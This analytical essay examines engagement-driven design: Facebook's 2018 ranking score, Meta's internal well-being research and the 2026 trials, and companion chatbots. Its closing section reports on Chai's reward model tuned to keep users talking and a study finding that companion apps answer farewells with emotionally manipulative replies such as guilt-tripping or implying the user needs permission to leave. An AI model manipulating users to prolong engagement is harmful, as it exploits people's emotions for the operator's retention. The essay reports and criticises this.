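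Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the system would predict which posts people would want to interact with their friends about and rank those higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content, and pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions would lose the most reach. His examples of posts that would rank higher included a friend asking for advice and a news article "prompting lots of discussion", and he noted with approval that live videos got six times as many interactions as regular ones. Facebook would still demote posts that goaded people into commenting ("engagement bait"), but his description did not distinguish friendly discussions from hostile ones.

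Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) described a reduction in unpaid posts, or "non-advertising content", from publishers and brands, so a business that lost its free audience had a new reason to buy ads.

Time spent on Facebook had already fallen by 50 million hours a day before the new ranking launched, although people often cite the fall as a result of the ranking. Zuckerberg reported the figure to investors on January 31, 2018, and tied it to changes made in the previous quarter, when Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos. The reduction was about 5% of all time spent on Facebook, or roughly two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Revenue in the same quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, mainly because advertisers were paying more per ad, so other factors in Facebook's income more than made up for the lost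 time.

### A business worry about comments

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' sake. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress, the US securities regulator and the press thousands of pages of internal documents, which show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people write something of their own for all their friends, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

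This was a commercial threat as much as a social one. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the company has for years warned investors in its filings that revenue may suffer if users "decrease their level of engagement". A social network also particularly needs posts and comments, because other users come to see them. Someone who watches videos for an hour sees plenty of ads but gives their friends no reason to open the app.

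Staff never established why the numbers had fallen. A data scientist recalled in 2020 that the teams had looked into it and concluded that professional video was probably crowding out personal posts. An employee offered another explanation in a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?". Because the ranking system hid dull posts, people could accept friend requests from anyone without cluttering their feeds, so a "friend" came to mean someone who might one day post something interesting. The employee argued that people share less about their lives with an audience like that. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, but if the employee was right, Facebook's own ranking had helped cause the decline, and giving the same system a new goal might not reverse it.

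In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and also a business reason to act, because people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The employee may well have been sincere, but was also assuming that the conflict of interest doesn't exist, since anything that harmed users would eventually drive them away.

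### How the score worked

Facebook built the first version of MSI in just over a month to have it ready by the end of 2017. Metz's CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from that December in which staff asked how they could use rigorous science to set the weights in so little time.

Each interaction with a post earned points: 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The two news accounts differ on event invitations: Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. The company then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5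 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

MSI was a measure of success for the whole feed, and the ranking system pursued it by forecasting. In simplified form, the value of showing a post was the sum, over every kind of interaction, of

chance of the interaction × points × closeness.

In the first of two invented posts, a woman shares a photo of her father on the day he comes home from hospital. In the second, a man writes that anyone who opposes a new cycle lane is selfish, and an argument follows among his friends and then among strangers. In this example, friends' interactions count in full.

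| Interaction | Points each | The father's return | The cycle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 150 likes = 150 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Hearts or angry faces | 5 | 30 hearts = 150 | 20 angry faces = 100 |
| Full-sentence comments between friends | 30 | 8 comments = 240 | 30 comments = 900 |
| Full-sentence comments between strangers | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | none | 40 comments = 360 |
| Total | | 540 | 1,380 |

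The photo pleased up to 188 people. The 30 comments from friends on the second post could have come from just five people commenting six times each, yet those comments alone score more than everything the photo received. People who have been insulted write back in full sentences more readily than people who are glad about a recovery, who press a heart. A comment such as "You have no idea what you're talking about" earns the same 30 points as a note of sympathy. Removing the points for angry faces would lower the second post's score only to 1,280.

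Parts of this formula follow the research. Burke and Kraut had found that written comments improved well-being, that likes did not, and that closeness mattered. The formula accordingly made a comment worth 30 likes and a stranger's comment worth less than a friend's. But it also let a reshare score as much as a personal comment, although broadcasting to a wide audience did nothing for well-being in Burke and Kraut's data. Users had also told Facebook that they placed little value on having their posts reshared. If talking to strangers brings no benefit, the multiplier for strangers' comments should have been close to zero. At 0.3, a hundred comments from strangers counted as much as 30 from friends.

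Some of these departures come from how staff set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that this seemed limited because the note did not mention asking about the content of the posts and comments. Staff also ran experiments in which they gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write. A weight derived this way reflects how well a kind of feedback gets people to produce more content, which Facebook was short of, rather than how much good the feedback does.

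### What staff found

The change improved several measures the business cared about. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. A research note from November 2019 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz reports from the 2019 note that people spent longer looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither article establishes whether they did.

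The change also had benefits for users. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to people than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded BuzzFeed's most divisive material. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of that year. Facebook's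 staff checked his claim, and a memo that November, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", compared the feed to fast food. It found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers passed on an estimate from a Polish party's social media team that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain felt trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

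This is good evidence that people inside Facebook had serious warnings, but weaker evidence about how much harm MSI did. The parties had reason to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, and negative comments could correlate with clicks under almost any ranking system. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied in 2021 that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some had been growing for decades before social media. A later experiment supports part of his reply. Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their views did not become detectably less polarised. The experiment could not test the parties' claim, because publishers and politicians write for the feed that most people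 have, and changing it for a small group gives them no reason to write differently.

### Which fixes the company accepted

Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to limit harmful content, focused on reshares. The ranking system included a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher in a user's feed because strangers were likely to respond to it, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of bringing friends closer together.

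| Proposed change | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Show fewer "deep reshares", which reach people who are not friends or followers of the original poster | Introduced it in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia | It reduced inflammatory content |
| Remove downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted it in spring 2020 | Early tests showed less false content |
| Remove downstream MSI for all posts | Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly in April 2020, but was open to testing | It might reduce MSI |
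| Give angry reactions no points | Cut them from 5 points to 1.5, then planned a cut to zero for around October 2020 | Staff wanted MSI to capture "more useful interactions" |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Expanded tests in August 2021 | The costs of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such topics |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team that briefed Zuckerberg, recorded the April 2020 decision in a memo to colleagues. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Hagey and Horwitz take this to mean that Zuckerberg put engagement ahead of a fix for false and divisive content.

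He could have had a more defensible reason. If Zuckerberg still believed that MSI measured benefit to users, he was weighing one benefit against another. By then, however, his staff were using MSI to track growth. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note that proposes testing the same fixes in countries at risk of violence, lists MSI among the "core growth metrics", next to the number of sessions. Because the company had introduced MSI as a measure of what was good for people, even if it reduced engagement somewhat, a manager could now refuse a fix on the grounds of "meaningful social interactions" without saying, or perhaps even noticing, whether he was protecting users' well-being or growth.

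Facebook also had mixed motives when it cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. Before choosing zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 points would be "more externally defendable". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post that after the change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. Their activity on Facebook did not fall, so the company could have dropped the weight without losing activity during the three years it kept it.

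Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any system that optimises for something, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI had not been a "sea change". She said Facebook had tested it three times before launch and continually updated the formula using research and feedback from users.

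### Did research or revenue choose the goal?

*Social Capital on Facebook* (Burke, Kraut and Marlow, 2011) distinguished one-on-one communication from broadcasting and passive reading more than six years before the announcement, so Facebook did not invent the research to suit the moment. But the company did not make the behaviour favoured by this research its main goal until late 2017, when comments were falling and it needed more of that behaviour.

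Critics quickly noticed that the remedy suited Facebook's business. Quartz remarked in December 2017 that Facebook's solution to the harm it had admitted was "more Facebook". Niall Docherty developed the point in *Facebook's Ideal User* (2020). He reads the company's research and advice as describing an ideal user who looks after their own well-being by forming healthy habits on Facebook. The main habit is interacting with others, which builds social capital, the support and opportunities that people get from their connections. This implies that a person who feels bad has used the product wrongly and should use it differently. It leaves out the option of using Facebook much less and the question of whether the design is at fault. The healthy user's activity also supplies the company with content and data.

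Docherty explains well how a biased conception of well-being can look like neutral science. His critique does not show that the conception is false, because the interests of a firm and its users sometimes coincide, and hearing from close friends probably is good for people. Facebook also changed the product itself in 2018, rather than leaving everything to its users' habits.

There is a reasonable case that Facebook meant what it said. It publicly forecast a fall in the engagement that advertisers pay for, and its shares lost more than 4% the next day. It reduced traffic to publishers that had kept people on the site for years, and it showed fewer viral videos, which a firm that cared only about quarterly engagement could have kept. It also employed researchers who published unflattering results and let staff criticise the ranking system in writing.

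We would also expect all of this from a firm that accepts a short-term loss to keep its users, as Zuckerberg told investors Facebook was doing. A better test is whether Facebook's response to evidence against MSI depended on what the evidence threatened. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. They recommended making up the loss with more video, and by the end of September the company had a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video in 11 countries. Zuckerberg had justified MSI by saying that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. The added video helped the number of daily users, but nobody seems to have found that it was better for people in those 11 countries.

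The evidence of harm to users got a slower response. Users reported worse feeds in the summer of 2018 and the memo on outrage appeared that November, but Facebook did not remove downstream MSI from civic and health posts until 2020, and it was still only testing broader limits for political posts in August 2021. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because a worse public conversation is harder to measure than a drop in daily users. But revenue shapes belief partly through this difference in measurement, since Facebook had built precise tools to track the loss of users and not the damage to public conversation.

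A biased idea of what benefits users, measured by a poor proxy, seems to explain the 2018 decision better than deceit does. Facebook took the part of a modest finding about close friends that suited its needs and stretched it to cover reshares and strangers. The refusal in April 2020 comes closer to a knowing trade-off, because Zuckerberg had heard the case for the fix and made his approval depend on how much Facebook would lose by it. But the evidence for this is a colleague's summary of a meeting, and the harm under discussion was misinformation and division, not how users felt. Meta's later research on well-being and the evidence that came out in court bear more directly on what executives knew about how users felt.

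Facebook's commitment to interaction between friends did not last. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that better ranking of public content would do more. In 2022, as Every's *Facebook’s Capitulation* recounts, Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app, wrote an internal memo setting out a plan to turn the feed into a "discovery engine" that would recommend posts from people users did not know. Facebook could have cited new evidence for the change, since reviewers had by then begun to question whether passive use is harmful, but the reason for the plan was competition from TikTok, whose users mostly watch videos by strangers.

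## Meta's internal research and the 2026 trials

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, studied its users' well-being for years and published only part of what it found. Much of the rest came out through lawsuits, including a group of cases in which US school districts sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. The districts' lawyers obtained internal documents and questioned current and former staff under oath. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages, quotes the documents and testimony at length.

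The brief gives an unusually detailed view of what Meta measured, but it was written to win a case. Its quotations are selective, often a few words from a long document, and Meta disputes its account.

### A week without Facebook

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, much like the one in which Allcott and colleagues had paid people to leave Facebook. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. It hired the survey firm Nielsen as a partner. Staff thought the design was much better than that of outside research and called Mercury one of the company's first causal studies of Facebook's effect on people's lives.

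In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal slides from September 2020. Meta then halted the project, saying internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers.

Meta still defends the decision. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that a spokesman called the study's method flawed. Andy Stone, the spokesman who had defended the 2018 ranking change, said in a statement quoted by LegalReader that Meta had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, had used the pilot to check whether the design worked, and had stopped because it didn't.

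Expectation effects are a problem here because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and researchers can't give them a placebo. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it and answer the survey accordingly.

Meta stopped Mercury because participants' opinions of Facebook could have coloured their answers, but this objection applies to every experiment of this kind. Meta accepted the same flaw in the much larger deactivation experiments before the 2020 election, which its researchers worked on and which also relied on people's own reports of how they felt. The publication of those results in 2025 is evidence against the claim that Meta buries every unwelcome finding, but it also makes the reason for stopping Mercury less convincing. In 2017, Facebook had also relied on Burke and Kraut's surveys, which were open to the same objection.

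Some staff doubted the explanation at the time. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect. A colleague wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

On this evidence, a biased view of what is good for users explains the end of Mercury better than a decision to knowingly trade their well-being for revenue. The people who stopped the study gave a scientific reason they could have believed. But they used the flaw they cited to end the study when they could have tried to measure it, for example by asking participants beforehand how they expected to feel. If Meta had written a rule before the pilot stating which result would lead it to stop, that would support Stone's account. Proof that the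 executives who stopped the study privately accepted its result would support the lawyers' account.

In December 2020 Meta told US senators in writing that it could not determine whether heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The districts' lawyers call this a lie. The Mercury pilot doesn't prove that, because the documents the lawyers quote describe people in general, not teenage girls. A 2019 internal presentation noted that young people openly blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, but their opinion is not a measured correlation. Even if Meta's answer was literally accurate, it gave senators little idea of how much the company had already looked into the question.

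### How many users had a problem

Meta's researchers also surveyed Facebook users about what they called "problematic use". They counted users as having this problem if, very often or all the time, they lacked control over their use or felt guilty about it, and their use also harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

In 2018 the researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers with a month of activity data. They classed 3.1% as severe cases and 55% as mild ones, and sent the results to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. In 2019 they rewrote the questions in the format of mental health scales, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and found that 12.5% had the problem. Because the questions and countries had changed, the increase from 3.1% to 12.5% is not evidence that the problem quadrupled.

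Meta published the lower figure, describing 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use in the United States. That description is defensible if "problematic use" covers only severe cases, since some people who report a problem would not meet a clinician's standard. But readers did not learn that another 55% had reported milder problems, and the districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the 12.5% figure. When the lawyers asked Zuckerberg about the 3%, he agreed that it represented millions of people.

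These surveys can't show that Facebook caused anyone's lost sleep, but they did give Meta a reason to doubt that heavy use meant benefit. In response to an internal study of self-control in December 2020, a senior data scientist who had taught a university course on addiction warned that relying on sessions, the number of times people open the app, rewarded Meta for making its products more addictive "without providing much more value". Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user predicts the same result.

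### Hidden like counts

In 2019, Instagram began testing the effects of hiding the number of likes on posts. Staff called this Project Daisy, and its stated purpose was to relieve teenagers' stress about how many likes they received. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on the documents that Haugen leaked, examines how the project developed.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Instagram's test of hiding like counts had not changed overall measures of well-being, and that staff had told Zuckerberg so. Executives still argued for a launch, because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. In May 2021 Instagram let users hide the counts. It said publicly that some people had liked the change and others had found it annoying because they used like counts to see what was popular.

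The districts' lawyers describe the test differently, alleging that users were less likely to feel worse about themselves when the counts were hidden, and that Meta backed away because the change hurt its metrics, including advertising revenue. Both accounts could be accurate, because hiding likes might reduce social comparison without changing a broad well-being score. Executives made a knowing trade-off if they accepted that hiding likes had this narrower benefit but kept the counts visible by default for the sake of revenue, whereas leaving the choice to users was a reasonable response to the evidence if they relied on the broad score.

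### Time as a goal, and what executives said under oath

A former Meta advertising executive testified that "more usage correlates with more money". Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, testified that Zuckerberg had suggested "that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017". An internal document estimated that a person who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over their lifetime, more than someone who joined later in their teens, because those who joined youngest stayed longest. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist and now a British member of parliament, said that bonuses went to teams that significantly raised engagement.

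In February 2026 a jury in Los Angeles heard from both executives. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. According to Reuters, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg had aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had once set such goals but had since changed its approach.

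The Associated Press reported that Zuckerberg told the jury he assumed people would use something more if it was valuable to them. When asked whether people also use something more if it is addictive, he said that this can be true but did not apply here (Bansal, 2026, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*).

Zuckerberg needed evidence other than use to support that answer, and his own researchers' surveys suggested that addiction might be raising use among a minority of users. His answer fits well with a biased conception of user well-being, since he may sincerely believe that use reflects value.

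Mosseri had told the jury a week earlier that he didn't believe people could be clinically addicted to social media, and had distinguished addiction from problematic use. He had a basis for the distinction, because psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction, but the distinction matters less to someone who keeps losing sleep because of an app. In Meta's own 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, 85% of those in the United States thought social media could be addictive.

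It is unclear whether Meta has stopped trying to increase the time people spend on its platforms. A company can stop giving its teams targets for time spent and still run a feed optimised to increase it. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years and is suing it for sex discrimination, told Bansal that growth goals were often framed in terms of engagement, opens per day and time spent. In internal messages quoted in the school districts' brief, employees describe ranking systems that optimise for sessions for all users, including teenagers.

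### Fixes that would have reduced use

The strongest evidence that Meta knowingly traded user well-being for revenue concerns fixes that its staff proposed. Simons testified that Facebook's advertising system showed new mothers ads that could make them feel bad about their bodies. He said a colleague had worked on ways to change this but could not launch them because people would have clicked on fewer ads. If this is accurate, Meta knew of a harm, had a remedy and rejected it for money. However, Simons was recalling a colleague's experience, and a written record of the decision would be better evidence.

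Another proposal was a chronological feed, which shows posts in the order people made them. Meta's ranked feed had led users to spend 40% more time in the app each day. An internal document from 2020 recorded that teenagers complained "bitterly" about Instagram's ranking and that many would change it before anything else. A researcher who suggested a chronological feed testified that colleagues laughed and said it would lower engagement.

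This case is less clear than the advertising one. Staff could have believed that teenagers misjudged what they would enjoy. The extra 40% could include friends' posts that would otherwise have been buried. But the researcher remembered hearing a reason about engagement, and nobody seems to have told them that ranking was better for teenagers.

Notifications at night are harder to defend as something users want, because a teenager who opens Instagram after being woken by one has not shown a considered preference for it over sleep. According to Meta's internal figures, 43.3% of teenagers on Instagram had at least one session a week between midnight and 4am. Among those whose late-night use was problematic, two-thirds began a session after a notification.

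### The verdicts

On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and operating their products and failed to warn users adequately of risks they knew about. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous. In June, the judge refused to set the verdict aside, and both companies are appealing.

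A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking state laws on child exploitation. Meta must also create a $567 million fund to address harms to children in the state, bringing the total to $942 million, according to The New Republic's *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case*. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading users on data privacy.

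Later cases about young users have produced more settlements than verdicts. Meta settled with two more plaintiffs in Los Angeles in October 2026, the second after jury selection had begun. That left Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta, Snap Reportedly Face New US Trial* reports that more than 3,000 similar cases are pending in the Los Angeles court and more than 3,800 in federal court in California.

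### What a negligence verdict establishes

To find a company negligent, a jury must think it more likely than not that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this contributed substantially to the plaintiff's harm. The jury doesn't have to find that the company intended or expected harm, so a negligence verdict is compatible with all three charges that critics bring against firms.

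The punitive damages relate more directly to what Meta knew. California law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can mean conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury therefore decided that an innocent mistake did not fully explain Meta's conduct. The finding does not show which decision the jury had in mind, and an appeal court could still overturn it.

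Legal critics think the case should have failed earlier. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. In his view, the plaintiff had to show, in ways the law recognises, that the company intentionally addicted users and that this harmed her. He expected experts to disagree about whether the law recognises social media addiction, and about how to divide responsibility between an app and the rest of a person's life. The companies pointed to Kaley's family history, her difficulties at home and school, and her learning disabilities. A therapist who had treated her in 2019 testified that social media could "make or break her mood".

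Meta's appeal also relies on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for most content that other people post. Supporters of this defence argue that design and content can't be separated, because nobody would keep scrolling through dull posts. If so, a claim about endless scrolling is really a claim about the posts. The plaintiffs reply that a company chooses autoplay and notification schedules whatever its users post. Their argument is persuasive for a notification at 2am, but less so for a ranking system, because ranking involves choosing which content to show.

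A verdict about one person also cannot establish how much social media harms people on average. Suppose an app lowers the happiness of 3 in every 100 teenagers by a full standard deviation and raises that of the other 97 by 0.03 standard deviations. The average effect is almost zero, but those three teenagers still have a serious complaint.

Researchers disagree about social media's average effect on adolescents. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that the harm is large enough to cause changes across the whole population. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not support such a claim. The trials concerned minors, who have less self-control than adults and whose parents may not know what they are using, so the verdicts are even weaker evidence about the average adult.

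### The August settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, and their case went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta acknowledged publicly. The states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close Instagram. They accused him of promoting it in public although few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

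The parties settled on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta gives the total as $18 billion, apparently because it includes a large award to Texas. The $17 billion maximum averages $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about three days of revenue.

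The changes to the product may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the new defaults for users under 18, some of which become stricter if other platforms accept similar terms.

| Term | Now | If other platforms join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which only a parent can lift | 2 hours | 1 hour |
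| Night-time block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Share of the money that Meta pays | About 70% | Up to 100%, if TikTok and YouTube also pay |

Meta must also stop notifications at night and during school hours, stop showing like counts to minors, and offer them a feed without personalised ranking. The Georgia Attorney General (2026) says the two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together and includes compulsory pauses, the first after 15 minutes of continuous use. These terms go well beyond the 2018 timers, which users could dismiss. They also apply to a teenager's friends, so a teenager who logs off at the limit misses less. This partly addresses the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students, though a teenager can still move to TikTok.

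The conditional terms fit Harris's 2013 argument that no company could stop competing for attention on its own. Meta's chief legal officer said the agreement's success depended on other platforms following its lead. Meta has a commercial interest in this, because limits on its apps alone would send teenagers to its competitors. The concern is still reasonable, since a teenager who spends the saved hour on TikTok has gained little.

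The settlement also takes some decisions about what is good for users away from Meta. Parents will control the time limit, and an independent auditor will have access to internal information and can report concerns to the attorneys general. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* reports that Meta will share data from consenting users with a new foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. If the foundation can choose its own questions and publish the answers, Meta will no longer be able to end a study like Mercury when it distrusts the result.

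## Companion chatbots and retention

Companion chatbots are sold as friends, partners or confidants for a continuing relationship. People return to a social network largely because their friends are there, whereas a companion app also supplies the friend. The firm therefore shapes what the friend says, and it earns more when the user keeps talking.

### What the apps sell

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied six widely used companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Such apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Their sessions can last as long as those of games, but many users eventually leave, so the firms have a strong reason to work on retention.

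Companion apps advertise different benefits. Replika is marketed as "The AI companion who cares" and Flourish as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy". PolyBuzz offers "unrestricted" chats with more than 20 million characters, while Character.ai promotes the millions of characters its users have made. A company that sells its app as entertainment can reasonably count an absorbing hour as a success, much as a film studio can. But when a company advertises its app as caring about users, the length of their sessions can't show whether they got the care they were promised.

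### Chai's reward model, 2023

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research trained a chatbot to keep people talking and tested the method on its own app. The language models are long out of date, and the paper is a rough draft in which some results still read "X%", but it sets out exactly what the company counted as a good reply.

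The team started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict how users would respond to a reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team inferred the quality of each reply from what users did next. They tried three definitions of a good reply:

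- The user kept writing. In the simplest version, one further message was enough, so in a conversation with ten replies the first nine were good and the tenth was bad. A later version required two further messages.
- The user did not press the button that asks for a different reply.
- The user gave the reply at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

Under the first definition, a user leaving always counts against the chatbot. Suppose a user is nervous about a job interview, talks it through, feels calmer and goes to bed. The reply that calmed them gets a bad label because it was the last one, while a reply that left them worried enough to write again would have got a good label.

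Chai tested the first two definitions, and a combination of them, on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
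| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13. The abstract says that a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention, but the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

The definition that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. This partly supports treating retention as a sign of benefit. Users returned more often to a chatbot whose replies they had not rejected, so retention reflected something they cared about and was a better guide to their satisfaction than session length. But it is weak evidence about their lives outside the app, because a user might reject a reply for being dull or out of character and keep one that encouraged them to cancel dinner with a friend.

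Star ratings were the only signal in which users gave an explicit opinion, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies matters more than picking the best ones. These gains were much smaller than those from predicting whether the user would keep writing, but Irvine and colleagues thought ratings might still help when combined with the other signals.

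The researchers who studied Chai's chatbots assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and did not measure loneliness, mood or time spent with other people. They also remarked that commercial firms often aim to optimise retention. Because they treated engagement as the purpose of the product, they did not have to ask whether what was good for the company was also good for the user. Treating engagement as the purpose is reasonable for a game, but Chai's chatbots also played friends and mentors.

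### How six apps respond to a goodbye

The interests of a companion app company and its users differ most clearly when a user wants to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, so manipulative replies to goodbyes will mostly affect an app's most engaged users.

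To test the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each of the six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Showed ads | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
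|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The abstract originally gave 43%, which the researchers have since corrected to 37%. The corrected abstract is still slightly misleading because it applies that figure to all 1,200 farewells, when the share is 31% with Flourish included.

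About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot acted as if the user needed its permission to leave, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm.

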